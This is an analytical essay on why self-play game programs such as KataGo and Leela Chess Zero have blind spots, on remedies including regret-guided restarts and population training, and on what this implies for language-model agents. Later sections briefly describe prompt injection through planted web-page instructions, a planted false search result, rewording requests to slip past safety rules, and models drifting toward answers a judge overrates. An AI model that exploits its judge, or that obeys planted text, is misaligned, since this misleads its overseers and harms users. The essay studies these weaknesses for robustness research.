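Zhou and Riis found a comparable failure in Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero. In a position from one of its games, White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela did not find the mate after examining more than a million positions, even though its policy head had given the winning move a probability of 16.5%, the second highest. Conventional chess programs would find the mate almost at once.

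### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, made a similar comparison in two other games, Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with every square below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left corner loses.

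They compared ordinary AlphaZero-style training with a version that also learned from an exact solver. The added term in the training loss is small when the policy head gives high probability to the solver's best moves:

$$L=L_{\text{policy}}+L_{\text{value}}+\lambda L_{\text{solver}}$$

Search and self-play were otherwise unchanged. The researchers then checked the moves in 60 complete games per program and board, and in a smaller set of positions reached by random play:

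| Game | Training | Games without a mistake | Best moves in full games | Best moves from random positions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chomp, 9×10 | Ordinary | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | With solver | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Ordinary | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | With solver | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | Ordinary | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
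| Connect Four | With solver | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |

The Connect Four measure can count a move as a mistake even if it doesn't change who wins, because the solver scores faster wins and slower losses higher.

Ordinary training did well on square Chomp boards. In the published games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the program made the best move every time it had a winning position. The first player has a simple strategy on these boards, which is to take the square diagonally next to the corner, leaving two arms of equal length, and then copy each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. The 9×10 and 10×11 boards lack this symmetry, and on them the program got the first move wrong in all 60 games.

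Kong and colleagues also measured how often self-play reinforces a wrong evaluation. In 814 positions from the ordinary Connect Four program's games, the player to move would lose if both sides played perfectly. That player won from 117 of them (14%) because the opponent made mistakes. Such results train a value head to rate lost positions as won. The same process could have preserved KataGo's misjudgement of rings, although nobody has measured how often it happened in KataGo's training.

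### A hard rule or a rare position

The failures on opening moves cannot be due to the positions being rare in training. Every seven-heap game of Nim in training began from the same position, but the program could not find any of its three winning moves, even with more than four million search steps. The opening position in rectangular Chomp also came up constantly in training, and the program did not learn the right first move.

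Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to find the cause. They replaced the neural network with tables that store a separate policy and value for each position, and trained them on five-heap Nim in the same way. The policy table was about twice as accurate as the policy head, so search and self-play were producing useful information that the network did not learn well. But the value table did no better than the value head.

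Zhou and Riis also changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. They conclude that parity was the main obstacle. But the new game is also much easier in other ways, because the same simple strategy works in every position, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of parity as well as they suggest.

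In Chomp, a network of the same design played 60 perfect games on the 10×11 board after training on better targets, produced with the solver's help. The architecture was therefore not the reason ordinary self-play missed those moves. But the Chomp programs trained on only 7,000 self-play games and the Connect Four programs on 14,000, compared with 4.2 million in KataGo's original run. Much longer training might have corrected some of the mistakes without a solver.

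The program that played those 60 perfect games still chose a wrong move in six of 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that it had learned the positions that arise in perfect play and remained unreliable elsewhere. That would resemble a coverage gap, but the evidence is mixed. On the 9×10 board, the program did better from random positions than in full games. Random play also includes mistakes by both sides, so some of the positions may be impossible for any opponent to reach against the trained program. Errors in those positions would not be part of a coverage gap.

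KataGo's trouble with rings seems to come more from their rarity in training than from a rule that is hard to learn, as in Nim. Counting a ring's liberties does not require computing parity, and adding a fairly small number of positions to KataGo's training greatly improved its judgement of the rings in the original attack. Its later defeats by new kinds of ring suggest that it did not learn a general rule from those positions. Programs trained on Nim also failed to learn a general rule, but the two failures may have different causes.

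### Restarting from stored positions

If rare positions are the problem, one remedy is to start self-play games from different positions. People chose the ring positions for KataGo's training by hand, but a program can also collect starting positions automatically.

*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) introduced Go-Exploit, which keeps an archive of positions from earlier training. Some games start from the normal opening position and the rest from a random position in the archive. One version stores positions that occurred in games, and another stores positions that came up only in the search.

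AlphaZero deliberately varies its moves only near the start of a game, so it explores later positions less. Go-Exploit varies its moves in the same way after each restart, whatever stage of the game it restarts from. Its games are also shorter, so the same amount of play produces more final results for the value head to learn from. Trudeau and Bowling found that Go-Exploit learned faster than standard AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. Its way of choosing starting positions also worked better than KataGo's.

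This method improves exploration late in the game, but it may not help much with rare kinds of position. The program picks restart positions at random from the archive, where common positions appear many times. If 0.05% of the stored positions contain a large ring, only about 0.05% of the restarts will too. The archive of search positions might contain more large rings, but only if the search explores the moves that lead to them.

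*Regret-guided search control*, which Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, developed, selects positions that the program has misjudged. After a game, it calculates the *regret* of each position as the average squared difference between the program's later evaluations and the final result:

$$R(s_t)=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\bigl(V(s_i)-z\bigr)^2$$

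Here $V(s_i)$ is the search's value for the move it chose at step $i$, $z$ is the game's result and $T$ is the last step. An extra part of the network learns to rank positions by regret, including positions that the search reached but the game did not. The program keeps a small buffer of high-regret positions and starts half of its games from them. As the program learns to evaluate a position correctly, that position's regret falls and another replaces it in the buffer.

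Tsai and colleagues compared the method with standard AlphaZero and Go-Exploit after equal amounts of training data:

| Game | Elo gain over AlphaZero | Elo gain over Go-Exploit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Go, 9×9 | 76 | 96 |
| Othello, 10×10 | 70 | 50 |
| Hex, 11×11 | 84 | 122 |

Go-Exploit learned quickly at first, but by the end it was weaker than AlphaZero in Go and Hex. Tsai and colleagues think random restarts become less useful as a program improves, because the program already handles most stored positions well. They also continued training a strong 9×9 Go program. With regret-guided restarts, its win rate against a KataGo network of similar size rose from 69.3% to 78.2%, while the other two methods brought no clear improvement.

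In one 9×9 position that the method often selected, White could win only by creating a seki. White's win rate from this position rose from 47% to over 90% within a few rounds of training, and from 47% to 85% in another position with the same structure. The program had learned something that carried over to at least one close variant, and KataGo needs to generalize about rings in the same way.

However, regret reveals an error only if a game exposes it. Suppose KataGo gives the owner of a vulnerable ring a 99% chance of winning, which is 0.98 on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. If the opponent captures the ring and wins, the squared error is $(0.98+1)^2\approx 3.9$, close to the maximum of 4. If the opponent makes the same evaluation error and never attacks, the owner wins and the squared error is only $(0.98-1)^2=0.0004$. The method would treat the position as one that KataGo already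 evaluates correctly. Once self-play had produced a few successful attacks, the method could greatly increase the number of ring positions in training, but it might never find the first successful attack.

Tsai and colleagues say their method improves robustness, but they report no test against an adversary trained to beat the finished program. Their evidence, like Trudeau and Bowling's for Go-Exploit, comes from matches with other programs. Both studies also used 9×9 Go, and the cyclic adversary won only on boards of at least 12×12. The gains in strength are therefore weak evidence about whether either method would protect KataGo.

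### Training against a population

Another remedy is to vary the opponents. Gleave and colleagues proposed continually adding new agents to a population and training against each fixed opponent for a long time.

*Policy-space response oracles*, a method Lanctot and colleagues published in 2017, builds such a population. It adapts the double oracle algorithm by using reinforcement learning instead of computing exact best responses. It trains each new policy to beat an equilibrium mixture of the existing ones, then adds it to the population.

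Suppose the population contains only KataGo and the cyclic adversary. The adversary wins, so the equilibrium mixture consists entirely of the adversary, and the next policy can beat it by playing like a careful novice. Once this novice policy is added, KataGo beats the novice, the novice beats the adversary and the adversary beats KataGo. The equilibrium now includes all three, so the next policy has to handle both ring attacks and ordinary play, a combination KataGo never faces in self-play.

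Lanctot and colleagues measured exploitability in a small poker game, where a computer can calculate the best response exactly. This evidence is direct, but the game is vastly smaller than Go. They also found that agents trained together can become so dependent on one another that they fail against new partners or opponents.

DeepMind used a larger population of agents, which it called a league, to train AlphaStar for the video game StarCraft II. The league included *exploiters*, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, and the main agents then trained against them. These exploiters resemble the adversaries in Tseng and colleagues' experiment, but they were part of the training from the start. Vinyals and colleagues reported in 2019 that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Like KataGo's ranking, this does not show how well it would play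 against a newly trained adversary.

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), Czempin and Gleave tested whether training a victim against a population of adversaries would defend it against new ones. They suspected that earlier defences had failed because the victim met too few kinds of adversary. They trained victims against populations of different sizes in two simple environments, then trained new adversaries against the finished victims. Victims trained against larger populations tended to be more robust, and attackers needed more training to exploit them. Of these studies, this is the closest to how KataGo's defences were tested, but the environments were far simpler than Go.

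DeepNash, another DeepMind program, plays Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces. It learns by self-play, without a population or search, using modified rewards that penalise a policy for moving too far from a reference policy. When training settles, the current policy becomes the new reference and the process repeats. In theory, this leads the final policy towards an equilibrium, whereas fictitious play guarantees this only for the average of the policies from training. Perolat and colleagues reported in 2022 that DeepNash reached third place on Gravon, an online Stratego platform. Stratego is too large for anyone to calculate DeepNash's exploitability, so the evidence for the full game comes from matches.

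Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against a population of this kind. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, the victim played only closely related adversaries, one at a time. Czempin and Gleave's result is a reason to try more varied adversaries. But training five separate adversaries in each round, at the same average compute per adversary, would take about 25,600 GPU-days, more than the original victim's entire training took.

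## What the Go results imply for AI agents trained by reinforcement learning

Many AI agents are language models that carry out multi-step tasks, such as searching the web or writing and testing software. They first learn to predict a huge body of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Developers then often train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Some researchers see KataGo's losses as a warning that such systems will have serious gaps too.

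### The argument

Two papers on KataGo, by Wang and colleagues and by Tseng and colleagues, supply the premises:

1. Go is a favourable case for building a robust system. Its rules are exact, an opponent can only make legal moves, and in self-play each side already profits from the other's mistakes.
2. KataGo trained on tens of millions of games and became far stronger than any human.
3. Weak opponents still beat it, and newly trained adversaries overcame every defence that researchers tested this way.
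4. Open-ended tasks involve many more kinds of situation than Go, so reinforcement learning will leave gaps there too.
5. High average scores will not reveal these gaps, just as KataGo's rating did not reveal its trouble with rings.

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems are vulnerable. They mention that similar failures could do serious harm in automated trading and self-driving cars. Tseng and colleagues add that making a Go program robust need not reduce its ordinary playing strength, because perfect play has no weaknesses. They conclude that if robustness can't be achieved even in Go, it will probably be harder to achieve in open-ended applications.

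Later papers rarely apply this argument to language models explicitly. Howe and colleagues do so briefly, citing the attack on KataGo as one reason to measure whether larger language models are more robust. Two of the Go researchers are on their team, so the endorsement is not independent.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Go is easier than open-ended work in the ways Tseng and colleagues list, but harder in others. An opponent chooses every other move of a long game, and losing one large group can decide the result. An agent that repairs a program usually has no opponent. KataGo also started from random weights and learned only Go. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

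### Having gaps and failing in ordinary use

The argument can support two conclusions. One is that agents have gaps. The other is that these gaps would often stop an agent in ordinary use, and this depends on how often ordinary tasks lead into them. If the gaps $S_1, S_2, \dots$ do not overlap, the share of tasks that fail because of them is

$$F_\sigma=\sum_i d_\sigma(S_i)\,f(S_i)$$

Here $d_\sigma(S_i)$ is the share of tasks that enter gap $S_i$ under conditions $\sigma$, and $f(S_i)$ is the chance that the agent then fails.

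If Wu's estimate of how rarely large vulnerable rings arise naturally is right, KataGo would lose at most one ordinary game in a thousand because of them, even if it lost every game with such a ring. That would explain how KataGo stayed an excellent teacher and opponent for years while it had a serious gap. The cyclic adversary, however, raises $d_\sigma(S_i)$ to nearly 1.

This low figure does not apply to other agents either, because an agent that does varied work may have many gaps. If it handled 1,000 kinds of situation badly, and each came up in one task out of 100,000, together they would affect about 1% of tasks. Nobody has a complete list of gaps for any such agent, and the Go experiments give no way to estimate how many there are.

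Small errors can also add up over a long task. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested language models on winning positions in Chinese chess, where they had to complete the win against a defender. Google's Gemini agreed with the reference solution's first move in 45.1% of positions but won only 22.1%. If an agent makes an error with probability $\epsilon_t$ at step $t$, and the errors are independent, its chance of completing $H$ steps without one is

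$$\prod_{t=1}^{H}(1-\epsilon_t)$$

With a 1% chance of error at every step, an agent completes 100 steps without a mistake in about 37% of attempts. According to the study, this model is incomplete because errors are not independent and the wins were concentrated in particular positions. In many everyday tasks, an agent can also notice a mistake and undo it, which a chess player cannot do. Still, an agent can fail often at long tasks without a large gap like the one found in KataGo.

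### Obstacles that do not aim at weak spots

One objection to the argument is that somebody had to search for KataGo's weakness, and moves that were merely strange rarely exposed it. Broken web pages and vague instructions may be difficult for an agent, but nobody has chosen them because that agent will mishandle them.

Evidence on how agents usually fail supports the objection. *Blind Spots* (2026) sorted failed attempts at command-line tasks, using another language model as the judge. Repeating the same steps, ignoring the task's specification and checking the result poorly were among the most frequent failures for every model. All three were much more common in small models than in the large model GLM-5.2. These are failures of general ability that become less common as models improve, whereas KataGo's trouble with rings persisted as its general play improved.

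However, an attacker needs to search for a method only once, because other people can then copy it, as they did with the cyclic attack. The situation it exploits is then no longer rare for anyone whose opponents know the method.

Optimisation can also find weaknesses without hostile intent. When a model is trained to earn high scores from a second model that judges its answers, it tends to drift towards answers that the judge overrates. Developers can correct the judge with fresh human ratings, but only on questions that people can rate reliably.

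Some weaknesses take little effort to exploit. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) gave agents an artificial internet containing thousands of truthful articles, then placed one false article at the top of the search results, and the agents' accuracy fell sharply. People who used the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it. The human test was a check that the questions were answerable, not a broad comparison of people and models, but it shows that careful reading was enough to answer most of them despite the false article.

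Such conditions are common on the real web, where many people compete for the top search results and some publish falsehoods. How often an agent meets adversarial obstacles therefore depends largely on whether anyone gains from its mistakes. An agent that buys goods or acts on messages from strangers will meet many more than one that sorts its owner's photographs, even if nobody has trained a program to defeat it.

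### Agents that reason or learn during a task

The KataGo network that lost to the cyclic adversary had frozen weights, so it could not learn from its defeats. A person who lost a large ring of stones twice would soon start watching for rings. A language-model agent can reason at length before acting and keep notes about what went wrong.

Keeping the victim's weights fixed was realistic, since developers commonly release models that way. KataGo also looked ahead before each move, but its search relied on the same network that misjudged the rings.

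Reasoning in language models may be more flexible. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The tasks included math problems with misleading text added by an attacker, and questions to be answered from a web page containing planted instructions. The researchers only let the models reason for longer, without training them to resist these attacks or describing the attacks to them.

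In many of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the amount of reasoning increased. Extra search helped KataGo much less against the strongest cyclic adversaries. The tasks are too different to compare closely, but the language-model results weaken the claim that extra thinking will always fail as KataGo's search did.

The improvement was clearest where the rules were unambiguous. When a request fell under a vaguer safety rule, attackers could often find a wording that did not clearly break it, and more reasoning did not prevent this. In some tests, attacks became more likely to succeed with a little more reasoning, then less likely with further reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues also point out that a model has to know the relevant rules and be able to distinguish its instructions from other text, and longer reasoning provides neither.

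*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning protects a model more when the parts of an attacked input resemble its training data, because the model can then understand an unfamiliar whole by combining familiar parts. KataGo's search likewise depends on reaching positions that its training prepared it to judge. The paper also notes that the benefit Zaremba and colleagues found fades against attackers who can attack through images or use the model's gradients, which show how each change to the input would affect the output. It argues that reasoning can still help in these cases, and more so if the model is already fairly robust.

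Learning from a failure and reasoning about it are separate abilities. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) describes a language-model agent that lost an episode of a game called Circle-Cat, reflected on the loss and updated its written strategy. In the next episode it made the same kind of mistake, reacting to the most urgent nearby threat instead of considering the whole board. This example shows that an agent can write down a lesson without acting on it, but not how often that happens.

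Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence in which the victim keeps learning during an attack. There is no known published test of this defence on KataGo, so the Go results provide little evidence about agents that continue to learn while in use.

### Broad training and unfamiliar environments

In self-play, KataGo played only against versions of itself. A language-model agent is first pretrained on text about many subjects, and its reinforcement learning may include web navigation, programming, games and other tasks. If a lack of variety caused KataGo's gap, broader training should leave fewer gaps. Tseng and colleagues name diversity in training as one of the two missing ingredients, which supports this objection.

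Studies of agents in new environments also partly support it. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) used five environments to compare training in one with training in several. Training in several substantially improved generalisation, whether the environments came one after another or mixed together. Agents trained in sequence adapted to new environments without losing their skill in earlier ones. *AgentRL* (2025), which describes a system for training agents on many tasks at once, also reports "encouraging signs of generalization to unseen tasks".

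But reinforcement learning can also make an agent's behaviour narrower. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) tracks two measures during training. *Pass@1* is the success rate of the agent's most likely attempt, and *Pass@k* records whether at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. In two puzzles and a navigation game that pretraining had covered poorly, Pass@1 rose slightly while Pass@k fell steadily, so the agents became a little more reliable on average but solved fewer problems within $k$ attempts. In a household simulation and an online shop, however, Pass@k rose strongly with training.

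Self-play may discourage exploration in a similar way. In both cases, training strengthens what already works and may stop the system from trying actions that would teach it something new. The language-model result also suggests that broad pretraining protects an agent mainly in environments that resemble the pretraining data.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models generalise better and so resist attacks better. Howe and colleagues attacked models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns. When the models classified film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one of the largest. On spam detection, however, a model more than 50 times as large as another was easier to attack. The smallest and largest models classified at least 98% of ordinary messages correctly, so accuracy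 on ordinary messages was a poor indicator of robustness.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which compares attacks by the computation they require, also finds that increasing a model's size helps more against some kinds of attack than others. These results support the fifth premise for deliberate attacks. But they come from models that classify or answer text, and they do not measure how well an agent handles unfamiliar work when nobody is attacking it.

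### What ARC-AGI-3 shows about unfamiliar situations

ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of that ability. It consists of small puzzle games that agents see as coloured grids. Agents get no instructions or stated goal, so they have to explore and work out the rules and what counts as winning. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them completed.

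The best AI score at ARC-AGI-3's release in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The first published results gave the best score as 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it can remember between moves. With a second harness, which used memory features designed by OpenAI, the model scored 99.9%.

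Such a rise in six months is strong evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning leaves agents helpless in unfamiliar environments, though the March scores could be read as support for it. The designers deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, yet Astra worked out their rules and, with OpenAI's memory features, usually needed fewer actions than the typical person.

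The difference between the two harnesses also shows that a low score can have causes other than unfamiliarity. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when it could keep its reasoning between moves and compress long histories. It completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard.

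Preparing a model for one kind of test can raise its score on that test without helping it on others. With a hand-built harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game and 0% on another game. *ARC-AGI-3* also warns that model developers can train a model on so many similar puzzles that it hardly has to adapt to a benchmark. The benchmark's developers believe this happened with the two earlier ARC tests, intentionally or not.

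Something similar may have affected Claude Opus 5, which raised the record on the official leaderboard from 7.8% to 30.2% in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. It did well on a game with common mechanics but scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. The creator of Witness thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same type. His test results don't show what data Anthropic used, and two games are little evidence. If he is right, the model's training closed many gaps within one type of puzzle and fewer outside it.

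Even a very high score says little about rare failures. For each level an agent completes, the test compares its number of actions $a$ with a human baseline $h$:

$$S=\left[\min\left(1.15,\frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2$$

The final score averages these results, with more weight on later levels and a limit that prevents fast levels from making up for unfinished ones. An agent that completed every level but always needed 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 62.7%. An agent that matched people in 63% of the games and failed completely in the rest would score nearly the same. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent is slow but dependable or has large gaps, so anyone looking for gaps also needs the results for each game.

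The test set used for these scores is also small, with only 55 games. If an agent completed all 55, we could say with 95% confidence only that it would fail in fewer than about 5% of games of the same kind. An agent that fails once in 1,000 games has about a 95% chance of completing all 55, but at the same rate it would fail about ten times in 10,000 tasks. The test also has no opponent who looks for those failures and deliberately causes them.

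ARC Prize says the games have fixed, predictable mechanics and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Astra's score is good evidence that an agent can learn many unfamiliar rules quickly, but it cannot show how the agent would perform against someone who used thousands of GPU-days to search for a game it could not learn.

### Repairing gaps after someone finds them

Adding a few positions with ring-shaped groups to KataGo's training greatly weakened the original cyclic attack. If gaps in AI agents are as easy to fix, developers could wait for the first reports of a failure and correct it before it causes much harm.

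The repairs to Go programs stopped the known attack but not close variants of it, and finding the attacks took most of the effort. Language models show a similar pattern. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer attacked examples to learn to resist an attack, although they used more computation. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) continues this work by measuring how much computation it takes to reduce an attack's success rate to 10%. Larger models needed less computation relative to their pretraining. But when the models were trained against a weaker attack instead, no model of any size reached the target.

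Repairs should work better against ordinary obstacles than against attackers. If an agent fails on a particular kind of web page, its developers can train it on similar pages, and the pages will not change to defeat the repair. An attacker, however, will look for a new variant of the attack. Zaremba and colleagues compare defending language models to a game of "whack-a-mole" because developers cannot list all possible attacks in advance.

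Repairing KataGo after a failure is acceptable because it has only lost a game. But a mistake by an agent that moves money or deletes records may be impossible to reverse, so such an agent needs limits on what it can do before anyone knows where its gaps are.

### Human blind spots

People also have blind spots. They fall for optical illusions and fraud, and they can prepare badly for an unusual opponent. A 2023 study by Veerabadran and colleagues found that subtle image changes designed to mislead computer vision also influence human judgement. People can do ordinary work despite these blind spots, so a blind spot alone should not disqualify an AI agent either.

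This is a good reply to anyone who demands a system without weaknesses. But the human standard that Tseng and colleagues use already allows for weaknesses that people share, and KataGo still does not meet it. In the test with the false article, the agents also made mistakes that most people using the same search tool avoided.

A trick that deceives one person may not work on the next, and people warn one another. But all copies of a released model have the same weights, so an attack that works reliably on one copy will probably work on the others until the developer changes the model. Because one discovery can affect every user, a gap that hardly ever matters in ordinary use becomes much more useful to an attacker.
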